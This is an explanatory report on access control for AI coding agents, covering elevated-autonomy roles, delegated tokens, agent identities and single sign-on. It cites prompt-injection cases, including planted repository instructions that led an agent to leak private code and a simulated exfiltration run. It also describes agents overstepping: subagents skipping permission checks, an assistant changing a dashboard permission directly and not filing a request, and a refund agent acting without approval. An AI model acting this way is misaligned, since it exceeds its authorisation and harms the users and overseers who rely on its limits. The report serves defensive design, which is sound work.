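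Agents make self-approval more dangerous. If an administrator's agent runs unattended with the administrator's rights, an injected instruction could make it add an attacker's account to the elevated group. An approver who lets an agent read requests and recommend a decision also gives every requester a way to influence the recommendation, which is one of the patterns that Parisel's model flags as collusion. A person should make the decision, using a system that the requester's agent can't write to.

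The RBAC model can express part of this by making "unattended agent" and "access administrator" mutually exclusive roles, so that nobody holds both. Where a product doesn't enforce this, someone has to check for people who hold both roles. In Anthropic's products, administrators can open a member's "effective role", which shows each of the member's capabilities and administrative permissions and the role that grants it.

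A five-person company can't fully separate these jobs, because the person who administers the accounts probably also runs the agents. Having two people approve each other's requests is a weaker control, since each has a reason to be lenient, but at least a second person knows about each run.

### Why roles multiply, and what can replace them

The "unattended agent" role records that Ben may leave an agent running, but not that Level 3 requires him to do so in a container and on test data. Adding a "container user" role and a "test repositories" role doesn't help while his developer role is active, since the agent could still reach production from his laptop.

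If only roles are available, an administrator has to create a separate role for each permitted combination of properties. Suppose a company has six departments, three grades of repository and two kinds of machine. Describing these properties separately takes $6 + 3 + 2 = 11$ roles, but covering their combinations takes up to $6 \times 3 \times 2 = 36$. Adding another property with four values raises that maximum to 144. Many of these roles would have one or two members, and a manager who has to review all 144 every quarter will probably start approving them without reading them.

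Attribute-based access control replaces the list of combinations with a rule about properties of the user, the resource and the circumstances. Level 3 might become:

$$\text{allow} \iff \text{eligible}(u) \wedge \text{container}(m) \wedge \text{test}(d) \wedge t < t_{\text{expiry}}$$

Here $u$ is the user, $m$ the machine, $d$ the data and $t$ the time. One rule replaces many roles, and unlike added roles, which can only widen access, added conditions can only narrow it. The drawback is that there is no longer a fixed list of who can run agents unattended, because the answer depends on the machine and the hour. The rule also needs trustworthy inputs, because Ben controls the outcome if his own laptop reports whether it is a container.

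Relationship-based access control derives permissions from recorded links between people and things. Ben might be allowed to run an agent on a repository because he maintains it, and lose that right when somebody else takes over. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, apply this approach to agents. They argue that roles can't capture conditions that change, such as the time or the type of device. In their system, each permission on an object has a set of users, which the system works out from the links, and a check asks whether someone belongs to it:

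$$\text{Check}(u, \ell, o) \iff u \in \text{Users}(o, \ell)$$

where $\ell$ is the permission and $o$ the object. A policy can build these sets with union, intersection and difference. Difference is what the company lacked in Cleo's case, because "eligible developers, except contractors" is now a valid rule. Existing roles can stay, since the system treats a role as one more group.

Ibrahim and Li illustrate the approach with a user, Bob, who delegates to an agent for one hour. The system opens a session for the agent in the engineering department's scope, which also contains a folder that Bob may view. An agent can read the folder only if it has a session in the folder's scope and its chain of delegation starts with somebody who may view the folder. When the hour ends, Bob's agent no longer meets the second condition and loses access, without anyone having to edit Bob's own permissions.

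They add this to a company's existing rules without rewriting them. If $r_D$ is the set of people who already have a permission, the new set is

$$r_D \cup (\text{agents in scope} \cap \text{agents with valid delegation})$$

People keep the access they had, and agents can enter only through the intersection. Ibrahim and Li support the design with proofs and performance benchmarks on large synthetic models. That evidence doesn't show whether administrators would write the rules correctly or whether a company would have fewer incidents. Their worked example is about viewing documents, so a company would have to add its own permission for unattended runs.

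Relationship-based rules also take a lot of work to build. One component has to keep the links current, and others have to intercept each action and check it before it runs. Anyone who can write links can grant access, so the separation of duties has to cover them too. For a company whose developers mostly run one agent at a time, a short list of roles that record who is eligible, with a few conditions on where and when, is probably enough. Relationship-based rules become more attractive when agents routinely pass work to other agents, because a person's role doesn't record how far down the chain their authority should go. With Ibrahim and Li's approach, a company can limit the number of handovers, or forbid them by setting the limit to zero.

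### Choosing who is eligible and starting small

A developer who is eligible for a role can switch it on, but doesn't hold it all the time. Seniority is a poor test of eligibility. Senior developers often have the widest access, so an agent that runs under their accounts can do the most damage.

The task is a better guide. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) describes how Anthropic's security team, where Clinton is deputy chief, assesses a proposed use of an agent. The team asks what untrusted content the agent will read, what it can do and on whose behalf, how far damage could spread, and what the team will be able to observe. Suppose Ben wants his agent to refactor code overnight and consult public bug reports, which are untrusted. If he drops the bug reports and has the agent work from a copy of the repository, it will read only the organization's own code instead of anything posted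 on the public tracker, and the approver will have far less to worry about.

An approver can then grant eligibility for a type of work instead of as a mark of general trust. It also makes sense to ask whether the developer has a working container and knows how to stop a run. Job titles are less useful for deciding eligibility. Clinton reports that non-engineers used Claude Code to build the agents that Anthropic's compliance teams run. A rule that limited eligibility to engineers would have excluded the people who built those agents.

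Anthropic advises administrators to create the new roles first, then assign groups to them, check that everyone is in a group, move one pilot team to them, and only then turn the feature on for the whole organisation. Turning it on first would let people use it before the new roles governed their access. The group check matters because a member who moves to custom roles without a group loses every feature those roles control. Anthropic therefore suggests exporting the member list beforehand and moving people back to their old roles if something goes wrong.

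Anthropic follows a similar pattern internally, according to Clinton. Administrators enable a small group, watch the telemetry and then expand. Such a pilot is good at exposing configuration mistakes, which tend to appear in the first few days, but it reveals much less about rare accidents. If ten developers each use the role for four hours a week over five weeks, the company has observed 200 hours. If serious accidents happen once every 1,000 hours on average, the chance that the pilot passes without one is $e^{-0.2}$, or about 82%. Even after a clean pilot, the upper limit on the accident rate (at 95% confidence) is roughly $3/200$, or one in 67 hours, so a company that expands should keep watching as closely as before.

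### Switching the role on for a few hours

Under time-limited activation, an eligible developer switches the role on for a task and it lapses by itself. Suppose a company has 400 developers, of whom 40 are eligible, and each of the 40 activates the role for 4 hours of a 40-hour week. If they spread their activations evenly, the number who hold the role at a given working moment is

$$40 \times \frac{4}{40} = 4$$

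| Arrangement | Holders at a working moment | Hours of permission per working week |
|---|---|---|
| All developers hold the role permanently | 400 | 16,000 |
| 40 developers hold it permanently | 40 | 1,600 |
| 40 are eligible and activate it for 4 hours each | About 4 | 160 |

Developers won't choose their hours independently. If they did, more than eight would hold the role at once only about 1.5% of the time, but a deadline or a Friday afternoon could bring twenty activations together. A monitoring team therefore shouldn't treat every peak as an attack.

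The hundredfold drop in the last column overstates the fall in risk. The 160 hours are when developers wanted to run agents with less approval, and they would have run the same agents under a permanent role. Requiring activation removes the permission only from the hours when nobody needed it. This helps if a developer leaves bypass mode on by habit, or if a script starts an agent that its owner has forgotten about. It also helps against an attacker who takes over a developer's machine at a random moment, unless the attacker can also activate the role. An attacker can do that if activation takes one click, but it is harder if the developer must sign in again with a hardware key.

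The company also has to decide what happens if the role expires while the agent is still working. Ben's refactoring job takes ten hours. If he activates the role for four hours and the agent carries on after that, the limit only restricts when he can start. The system could stop the agent at four hours, which risks leaving the work half done, or return it to a mode that asks for approval, which would leave it waiting until morning. For a job like Ben's, it is better to activate the role for as long as the task needs and stop the agent when that period ends.

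Ben can activate his standing Level 3 entitlement himself and record a reason, but somebody else should approve each Level 4 task. For the most sensitive systems, a company could require approval from two of three possible approvers. Ibrahim and Li include this kind of rule among their types of delegation. A trusted component confirms that enough people have agreed before the system records the delegation.

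### What strict approval costs

If every activation required a second person, developers could get their work done in other ways instead. That is the argument against the requirement, although it looks safer and would remove the awkward distinction between the two levels.

Clinton writes that refusing requests for agents produces "shadow adoption", in which employees use agents that the security team can't see and generally can't switch off. He blames most of it on approved routes being too slow. He gives no figures, and he works for a company that sells agents and gains when security teams approve them. But the explanation is plausible, and developers can easily get around a slow route by writing a broad allow rule, using a personal account, or activating the role every morning in case they need it later.

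Suppose the company's 40 weekly activations all need approval, and the approver takes half an hour to respond on average. Developers wait 20 hours a week for 160 hours of use, which may be tolerable. Now suppose that one time in ten, the developer gets tired of waiting and runs the agent in bypass mode on a laptop, which adds up to four runs a week outside any container. If the approver refuses one unsafe request a week, requiring approval reduces harm only if that refusal prevents more harm than the four hidden runs cause. At Level 3 it probably won't, because a run in a container can't do much damage. At Level 4 a single refusal could save a production database, and approval should delay far fewer requests.

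An approver who sees 40 similar requests a week, nearly all of them fine, may become less attentive, like the testers who caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. A company can keep its approvers alert by sending them only the requests that need careful thought. It can also make the safe option quick to use. If Ben can start a ready-made container in a minute, he has little reason to use his laptop.

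### Expiry, review and an exemption that nobody checked

Eligibility should expire as well, perhaps after six months, unless the developer's manager renews it. A forgotten entitlement then lapses and its holder has to request it again, rather than keeping it until somebody goes looking for it. Activation records make the review easier, since a developer who hasn't used the role in three months probably doesn't need it. Daily activation is harder to interpret, because it may show real need or may mean that the person keeps reactivating the role to have permanent access.

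Scheduled reviews aren't enough, because an agent can change between them. Clinton describes an agent that handles security incidents at Anthropic. In November 2025 the team moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or prompts. During a later incident, the agent found the root cause before any human had arrived. It then asked a second agent over Slack to write the fix, something the first agent had never done before. A person reviewed the fix before it went into production, so the outcome was good. But whoever approved the first agent's permissions had done so for a model that didn't behave this way. A company should therefore review its elevated roles when it changes the model or the tool version, and when a developer changes jobs.

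Reviews also have to cover exemptions, which tend to sit outside the list of roles. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a large failure of this kind, drawn from the *Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic published on 14 August. The failure involved safeguards on what a model will help people with, not limits on an agent's autonomy. Anthropic runs classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but traffic from its human feedback platforms carried a flag, meant only for internal use, that turned the blocking off. About 50,000 people used those platforms, and most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these users, who generated around 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026, when the company discovered the gap.

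The same flag also turned off a log. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic lost the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nothing reached a reviewer, but it still had the transcripts. After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search them, and the model marked 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is reassuring, though it depends on how well Sonnet 5 selected the transcripts. Anthropic concluded that other, similar gaps were now more likely, and it raised its assessment of the biological and chemical risk as of February from "very low" to "low".

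An organisation that grants exemptions from approval prompts could make the same mistake. Reviewing changes to the policy wouldn't have caught this one, because the flag had covered the contractors since Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers. A reviewer would have had to compare the people the exemption was meant for with the people who were using it. For an elevated-autonomy role, this means matching the sessions that ran without approval to the list of eligible developers. If the list has 40 names and the sessions come from 300 accounts, something is wrong, even if no one has changed the policy in a year.

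The count is possible only if exempt sessions are still logged. Permission to skip logging should be a separate entitlement from permission to skip approval, and hardly anyone needs it. A session without approval prompts needs better records than an ordinary one because nobody was watching it run.

Some exemptions aren't in any policy. ai.rud.is also describes an Anthropic employee whose agent, working on a cluster with very sensitive resources, started subagents that skipped permission checks. The agent was following old instructions that nobody had revisited. A review of role assignments would have missed this, so the search also has to cover launch scripts, saved configurations and the instruction files that agents read. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has since begun work on controls that would prevent employees from accidentally running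 agents with weaker protections.

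## Choosing whose identity the agent acts under

A role can record that Ben may run an agent unattended, but someone still has to decide whose identity the agent uses to sign in to the repository. A repository or database can apply stricter rules to an agent only if it can distinguish the agent from the developer. If the agent signs in as Ben, the repository receives the same credential whether Ben or the agent is acting, so it can't make that distinction. The agent tool can still enforce a permission mode on Ben's laptop.

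There are three main designs: the agent can use the developer's credentials, act for the developer under a delegated token that names both of them, or have its own identity with a person recorded as its owner.

| | Developer's own credentials | Delegated token | Agent's own identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity the resource receives | Ben | Ben, with the agent named as acting for him | The agent |
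| What the resource's log records | Ben | Both | The agent, but usually not who asked |
| What an administrator can revoke separately | One of Ben's tokens, if the agent has a token to itself | The delegation, while Ben keeps working | The agent's whole identity |
| What happens when Ben leaves | Closing his account normally stops the agent too | The agent gets no new tokens for him, and old ones expire | The agent keeps running and needs a new owner |

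### Borrowing the developer's credentials

Having the agent act under a developer's identity takes the least work, because an agent tool on the developer's laptop runs under their account and can use the keys and logins already there. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agents and identity, describes this as a common and convenient way to deploy agents, but warns that it lets the agent impersonate the user.

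Suppose Ben's agent uses his account, and that account deletes a shared branch. The log would look the same whether Ben, his agent, or someone who stole his key did it. NIST says this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to show who did something so that they can't credibly deny it. Ben could blame his agent for a deletion he made himself. An agent can label its own commits, but the label proves very little because Git accepts whatever author name the committer types.

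Ben could at least create a separate token for the agent, which an administrator could cancel without locking him out. The repository would still treat whoever holds the token as Ben, and the token might grant far more access than the job needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that signs in to GitHub with a classic personal access token, an older kind of token that programs use in place of a password. A token with the `repo` scope gives the agent about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, for use in any repository the user can access. Summarising the open issues of one repository takes two tools, both read-only.

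In one reported attack, instructions planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. A fine-grained token that could only read the public repository would have prevented this. But the user's next request might be to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and the one after that might involve another repository. A developer who has to create a new token each time will probably soon create a broad one.

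Closing Ben's account when he leaves won't disrupt anyone else's work if the agent worked only for him. If his team had come to depend on a nightly job that used his token, the job will fail and they won't find out until the next morning. Closing the account also doesn't revoke shared secrets he gave the agent, such as a database password in a configuration file.

*What is Agent Privilege?* (2026), from Ping Identity, a vendor of access-management software, describes a more careful version of this design. It treats coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex as extensions of the user, with "no independent credential". The agent connects through a gateway that grants access for a limited time, inserts the credentials itself and applies rules to individual tools. The gateway's logs distinguish what the user did from what an agent did on the user's behalf.

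This avoids a lot of administration. If each of 400 developers ran three agents, giving every agent an identity would create 1,200 more accounts to register, review and close. An agent that only works for Ben on his own laptop doesn't obviously need one. However, the distinction appears in the logs only for traffic that passes through the product, which covers Git repositories and servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Ping Identity has a separate product for people who use databases and cloud command lines. An agent with a terminal can run those commands too, and if it does so under Ben's login, the log will presumably show only Ben's name.

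### Exchanging the developer's token for a delegated one

OAuth is a standard that lets a program obtain a token for a service without learning the user's password. An extension called Token Exchange, published as RFC 8693, lets a program trade one token for another. For Ben's agent, it works like this:

1. Ben signs in, and the agent tool receives a token that represents him, called the subject token.
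2. The agent authenticates with a credential of its own and receives an actor token.
3. The agent tool sends both tokens to the authorization server, the service that issues tokens, and says which service and which rights it wants.
4. The server checks both tokens, decides whether this agent may act for Ben and with what rights, and issues a new token.
5. The agent presents the new token to the repository, which can check and log both names.

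The Coalition for Secure AI is an industry group whose contributors include staff from IBM, Google and Amazon. Its guidance, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), lists the fields such a token should carry. The values below are invented.

| Field | Meaning | Value for Ben's agent |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` | The user on whose behalf the agent acts | `ben` |
| `act.sub` | The agent that is acting | `refactoring-agent-17` |
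| `scope` | Broad permissions | Read and write code |
| `authorization_details` | Specific operations or resources | Test branches of project A |

The actor token is optional in RFC 8693. If the agent tool leaves it out, the server can issue a token that names only Ben, which the standard calls impersonation. The agent would then still be using borrowed credentials, even though the company had built a token service. The Coalition for Secure AI prefers delegation for anything beyond simple, tool-like operations.

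A token exchange does not guarantee that the agent gets fewer rights than the user. The standard defines how to request a token and what it may contain, but leaves the choice of rights to the server. If the server copies all of the user's permissions into the new token, the log will be accurate, but the agent can still do everything the user can.

The agent must also be unable to reach Ben's own login. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, warns against leaving a refresh token beside a short-lived access token. A program uses refresh tokens to obtain new access tokens, so the agent would still have a long-lived secret. On Ben's laptop, an agent with a narrow token could read his saved GitHub login and use that instead. Running the agent in a container that holds only the delegated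 token therefore helps control whose identity it acts under, as well as limiting damage.

With both names in the token, the 3:12 deletion is much easier to investigate. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends logging the agent, the user, the resource, the decision and its reason for each significant action, along with an identifier that links events in the same workflow. An investigator can then look up everything the agent did for Ben that night and everything it did for anyone else.

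An administrator can also revoke the agent's token without interrupting Ben. In Anthropic's Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the computer's keychain, and the agent's virtual machine receives a token with fewer rights for each session, which administrators can revoke separately. How quickly revocation takes effect depends on how long tokens last and whether services check for it. For the same reason, when Ben leaves, a token the server has already issued may keep working for a while after his account is closed.

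### The intersection rule

Thakker's rule for an agent doing a task for one person is that it can do only what both the agent and the person may do. Adding the limits of the task and of the resource gives the full rule:

$$\text{effective rights} = U \cap A \cap T \cap P$$

Here $U$ is what the user may do, $A$ is the agent ceiling (the most this agent may ever do), $T$ is what the task covers, and $P$ is what the resource's own policy permits.

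Suppose Ben can read, write to and deploy project A, but can only read project B. His agent's ceiling is read and write, its task is in project A, and neither project's policy adds a restriction.

| | Read A | Write A | Deploy A | Read B | Write B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User rights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent ceiling | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Task scope | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
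| Resource policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Effective rights** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** | **No** | **No** |

The agent may read and write A and do nothing else. If the owners of A then froze the code before a release, their policy would remove write access, and the agent could only read A.

Roles combine the other way, by adding permissions together, which is how Cleo the contractor came to run agents unattended. If the repository added the agent's rights to Ben's, the two of them could do everything in the table. Ben could then write to project B by asking his agent to do it, even though he has no right to do so himself. The agent would then be a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler.

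The Coalition for Secure AI gives an example of a rule for an invoice agent that checks several limits at once. The service accepts a payment only if the agent has the invoice-agent role, the user is an accounts-payable analyst, the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list and the risk score is below 70. A manipulated agent could still make a bad payment of 4,900 to an approved supplier, but it couldn't send 50,000 to an unapproved one.

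The intersection can also permit more than it appears to. If project A deploys automatically whenever somebody merges code, an agent that can write and merge can also deploy, even if the table doesn't list that permission. Thakker recommends separating permission to propose an infrastructure change from permission to apply it, and sending the agent's changes through the same review as a human's. For project A, that means a policy that lets the agent write to a branch but not merge it.

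Task scope is the hardest of the four limits to write down, because people describe the outcomes they want. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an assistant meant to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried to change the permission directly instead of filing a request.

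The article's remedy is to turn the user's sentence into a specific record before the agent acts. The record names the agent, the user's account, the dashboard and one permitted action, which is to submit a single request for viewing access. The user confirms this record, and the system accepts it only once. A refactoring job involves thousands of actions nobody can list in advance, so Ben's task scope has to be broader, such as "test branches of project A". This scope still keeps the agent out of project B.

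The entitlement to run an agent unattended can determine which ceiling applies, but it shouldn't add anything to these sets. The ceiling for Ben's agent might include every branch of project A while he is watching, but only the test branches when the agent runs overnight. The repository can enforce that difference only if it can recognise the agent and receives a trusted signal that the run is unattended.

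### Letting an agent's rights grow and shrink

With a fixed ceiling, the GitHub user must still choose between a token that is too broad for most tasks and one that is too narrow for some. Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent hold a small baseline of rights and borrow more when a task needs them, up to a limit its owner has set. Borrowed rights expire, and borrowing them uses part of a budget that refills over time. The agent can see how much of the budget it would use when it chooses what to do.

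The cost of a right grows with its power. In their example, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The cost also grows as the session approaches a combination the organisation forbids, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and an outside channel all together. If the session already has a fraction $\phi$ of that combination, the system multiplies the cost by

$$s = \frac{1}{1 - \phi}$$

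An agent that has read public bug reports has one of the three properties, so $s = 1.5$, and reading a project's code uses 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public project adds an outside channel, which raises $s$ to 3. Reading and writing together use $3 \times (1 + 3) = 12$ units a minute. The system won't grant the third property for any number of units. Repeated requests raise the usage further.

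The properties stay with the session even after the rights expire, so an agent that has read public bug reports and then private code can't post publicly for the rest of that session.

The paper illustrates the scheme with a short simulation. An agent fixing a build borrows read access first, requests write access only once it has found the fault, and returns both when it finishes. It uses 93 units and has write access for 6 minutes. Requesting both for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240 units.

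In another run, the agent receives an injected instruction to collect private code and publish it. It gets read access to eight private repositories before its remaining budget is too small for a ninth, and the system sends the owner one request for access to 22 more. The budget runs out about ten minutes later, and the agent loses access to all eight. It publishes nothing, because the system refuses both of its attempts to open a public pull request.

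Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism and say the simulation isn't an empirical result. Nobody yet knows whether agents would choose rights that use less of their budget when they can see how much each right uses. Some evidence suggests they need that incentive. The paper cites a benchmark of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. The hard limits don't depend on the agent's cooperation, but they work only if every route to a resource passes through the system that issues the rights. A saved login on Ben's laptop would defeat the scheme just as it defeats a delegated token. The budget also limits how long an agent holds access, but this does little to stop it from copying a secret, which takes seconds.

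GitHub already provides part of this. A GitHub App, which is an account for a program, can obtain tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. For many teams, replacing classic tokens with these would probably bring most of the benefit with much less work.

### Giving the agent an identity and an owner

Thakker chooses an agent's identity by asking whether it does a job for the business or a task for an individual. An agent that sorts support tickets handles every customer's tickets and belongs to no single representative, so he would have it run under its own identity, with permission to read the queue and change only routing and labels. With no user behind a request, $U$ drops out of the intersection, and the agent ceiling has to block any access that the user's permissions would otherwise have blocked.

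Anthropic uses this design in Claude Tag, an agent that works alongside teams in Slack. *AI Agent Access Control*, from the identity software vendor Curity, describes and criticises the design. In a shared channel, Claude has service accounts (accounts for programs) in systems such as GitHub and a data warehouse. An administrator sets what these accounts can reach for each workspace or channel. Claude opens pull requests under its own name, and revoking its identity ends its access everywhere. In direct messages, Claude uses the user's credentials.

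According to Curity, Anthropic gives two reasons. First, agents now keep working long after the person who started them has logged off, so that person is no longer directing them. Second, in a channel with several people, any choice of whose permissions to use would be arbitrary, and access would change whenever someone joined or left. Both reasons are good ones for a team agent but weaker for Ben's overnight job, where one person set the task and a narrow delegated token can represent him while he sleeps.

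Curity agrees that the agent needs its own identity, but objects that requests sent to the data warehouse from a channel don't identify who asked. Suppose an intern asks Claude for salary figures that the intern couldn't query alone. If Claude's account can read them, the warehouse will return them. To prevent this, the administrator has to limit Claude's access to data that every member of the channel may see, and check it again whenever someone joins.

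The other main objection is that the service accounts stay valid between tasks, so an attacker could steal their credentials at any time. The risk depends on how long the tokens last, because a permanent account can still use tokens that expire within minutes, and Curity doesn't say how long Claude's last. Curity reports no incidents. It also sells a product with the features it finds missing, including tokens that carry both identities, though the salary example would be a problem regardless of who raised it.

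An agent with its own identity also keeps running after its creator leaves. If Ben sets up a nightly agent and then leaves, nobody is answerable for it. PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents*, an interview with the head of the security company Sequretek, points out that employees join, change roles and leave through a process that updates their access. But a developer can create or delete an agent inside an application without the identity team knowing.

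The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a registry that records each agent's owner, version and status. When a company retires an agent, it should revoke the agent's identity, invalidate its tokens, erase its private keys and cancel any rights the agent passed on. Recording an owner helps only if the company acts when that person leaves. It could suspend the agent when the owner's account closes, unless somebody else has already accepted responsibility for it.

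### The dispute over separate identity

Few people defend letting an agent do everything its user can. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said in MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*, "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles." People disagree about whether an agent needs its own credential before its access can be limited, or whether a gateway can limit an agent that has none.

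Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026) argues that permissions designed for people are too coarse for agents. In its example, a support agent has permission to write to the billing system because no narrower permission exists. When asked to refund a $10,000 order, the agent does so immediately. A human with the same permission would normally know that such a refund needs a manager's approval.

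In the proposed replacement, the agent's permission contains a limit, say $50. When the agent tries to refund $75, the check `refund_amount <= agent_limit` fails and the system asks a person. The agent receives a short-lived token only after a request passes, so it holds no refund rights between tasks.

This is a strong case for a separate agent ceiling, but it doesn't settle whether the agent needs a separate credential. A gateway like Ping's could apply the $50 limit to an agent without its own credential, as long as every refund went through the gateway. Auth0 sells a service that stores users' credentials and issues the short-lived tokens, and Ping Identity sells the gateway. Neither offers data showing that customers who adopt its design have fewer incidents.

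In May 2026, Anthropic asked whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit the user's permissions, and suggested the answer may be a blend. Its products already take different approaches. Cowork holds a reduced token for one user, while Claude Tag has its own accounts.

It seems right to use a blend of identities, chosen by level of autonomy. When Ana approves each command at Level 1, borrowed credentials behind a gateway are tolerable because she can usually say what she approved. An unattended run at Level 3 or 4 should have at least a delegated token that names the agent, because the log may be the only reliable account of what happened and an administrator may need to stop the agent at night without locking out its developer. Either approach could work at Level 2, though a delegated token is better where the tools support it. Jobs that serve a whole team should have their own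 identity and an owner.

### What NIST has asked and published

NIST is working on guidance for this problem. Booth and colleagues wrote its February 2026 concept paper largely as questions. They ask what information an agent's identity should contain, whether it should be permanent or last only for a task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware or software. They also ask how to handle an agent that acts for someone else, how to link its identity to the human who approves an action, and how to keep logs that nobody can alter without being detected. Software development is one of the proposed use cases. The project's initial scope excludes agents from untrusted outside sources.

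They also ask how a system should decide whether a user may see a result that an agent has combined from several sources. The intersection rule is weak here. Ben might be allowed to read each source, so every individual read would pass the check, but the combined answer could still reveal something the company meant to keep from him.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme entry for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In its first post in response, *Back to the Future*, NIST says agents need their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates the agent. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

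*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) followed on 27 October with ten principles. According to the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have an accountable identity, separate from those of the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it shouldn't be able to alter the record of its actions. Ping's design is hard to reconcile with a separate identity for every agent, although organisations are meant to apply the principles according to risk.

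According to Biometric Update, NIST also accepts that current standards and products don't fully meet every principle. NIST plans demonstrations and then a practice guide with example implementations and build details. The programme for Galluzzo's talk on 10 November still called the demonstration project a planned one.

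## Carrying the entitlement through single sign-on

Ben's employer has recorded that he may run an agent unattended, most likely by adding him to a group in its identity provider. The service that runs his agent has no such record, and the obvious way to send it that information is through single sign-on, which Ben already uses every morning. But companies set up single sign-on mainly to let people in, and it can be slow to update the service when someone loses a permission.

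### One request from start to finish

Suppose Ben wants to start his overnight refactoring job as a Level 3 run, in a container with test data. In a simple design, five things happen.

1. Ben opens the agent service, which has no session for him and sends his browser to the company's single sign-on (SSO) broker.
2. The broker sends him on to the identity provider, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra. Ben signs in there, and the identity provider returns a signed message to the broker with his name, email address and groups.
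3. The broker looks up the groups in a mapping table. Membership of `agent-unattended` gives Ben the Level 3 entitlement.
4. The broker issues a token of its own, which names Ben, carries the entitlement and expires after an hour.
5. The agent service, or a gateway in front of it, checks the token's signature and expiry time and that the broker issued it for this service. It then compares the entitlement with the run Ben has asked for, and either starts the container or refuses.

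The message in step 2 usually follows either SAML or OpenID Connect. SAML is older and uses a signed XML document. OpenID Connect adds sign-in to OAuth and puts much the same information in a compact token. The choice makes little difference to the agent service because it receives only the broker's tokens.

With either standard, the broker receives Ben's groups only when he signs in. A third standard, SCIM, lets the identity provider send account and group changes to other systems without anyone signing in. If Ben leaves the group, the broker can then receive that change while he is asleep and his agent is still working.

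Step 3 applies company policy. The identity provider records that Ben belongs to `agent-unattended`, but not what the group allows. Anyone who can edit either the group or the mapping table can therefore grant elevated autonomy, so the separation of duties has to cover both. The people who edit groups are easy to overlook because they often work on a help desk and may think of the group as just another mailing list.

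### Which component decides what

CNOE's *RBAC Architecture* documents a working version of this sequence in an open-source platform for running AI agents. It relies mainly on three components. Keycloak is the broker and accepts sign-ins from Duo, Okta, Entra or any other provider that supports OpenID Connect. OpenFGA is an authorization service that stores relationships such as "Ben is a member of the platform team" and answers yes-or-no queries about them. AgentGateway sits between the agents and their tools.

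The design differs from the simple one at steps 3 and 4 because Keycloak's token identifies Ben but does not list his permissions. A separate process turns his groups into relationships in OpenFGA, for example by linking an Okta group to the platform team. Older versions of the platform stored permissions as roles in Keycloak, but CNOE now tells its programmers not to check those roles in new code.

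When Ben starts an agent, the platform's web backend checks with OpenFGA whether he may use it. When the agent calls a tool through the gateway, a small program called a bridge validates the token again, extracts Ben's user ID and checks with OpenFGA whether he may use the gateway. The bridge can also check whether this particular agent may call this particular tool, but only if the company has set up a shared secret for signing the agent's ID. Without that secret, the bridge can't reliably tell which agent is calling.

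| Question | What answers it |
|---|---|
| Is this Ben, and which groups is he in? | The outside identity provider |
| Is this a genuine, unexpired token? | The gateway and the bridge, using Keycloak's signature |
| Which team does each group belong to? | The platform's synchronisation rules |
| May Ben use this agent? | OpenFGA, when the web backend asks |
| May this agent call this tool? | OpenFGA, when the bridge asks |
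| May Ben run the agent unattended? | OpenFGA, if the company adds a relationship for it |

The last row is an addition to CNOE's checks, which cover who may use an agent and which tools it may call. A company would have to define its own permission for unattended runs, such as `user:ben can_run_unattended pool:test-containers`. Attaching the permission to a pool of containers is better than attaching it to the agent, because the same agent on Ben's laptop would be at Level 4.

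Keeping permissions out of the token requires running another service and synchronizing it with the identity provider, but it lets an administrator see in one place who holds an entitlement and remove it without waiting for a token to expire. The platform also writes OpenFGA's decisions about agents, including refusals and failed checks, to a single audit log.

### Why a valid sign-in isn't enough

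By default, CNOE's access tokens last an hour, but the platform renews them silently while Ben keeps using it. His session ends after eight idle hours or 24 hours in total. At ten in the evening, a valid token may therefore show only that somebody signed in as Ben at nine that morning. Since then, a colleague could have sat down at his unlocked laptop, or malicious software could have copied the session. An agent already running on the laptop could also use the browser session to start a second, less restricted agent.

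Most companies accept this risk for ordinary work because asking people to sign in every few minutes would be too disruptive. An unattended run is different because Ben won't be there to notice anything odd. The agent service should therefore ask for a step-up sign-in, meaning a fresh and stronger one, before it starts the run. A hardware security key suits this well because somebody has to touch it, so an agent that controls Ben's browser can't complete the sign-in just by clicking "Approve".

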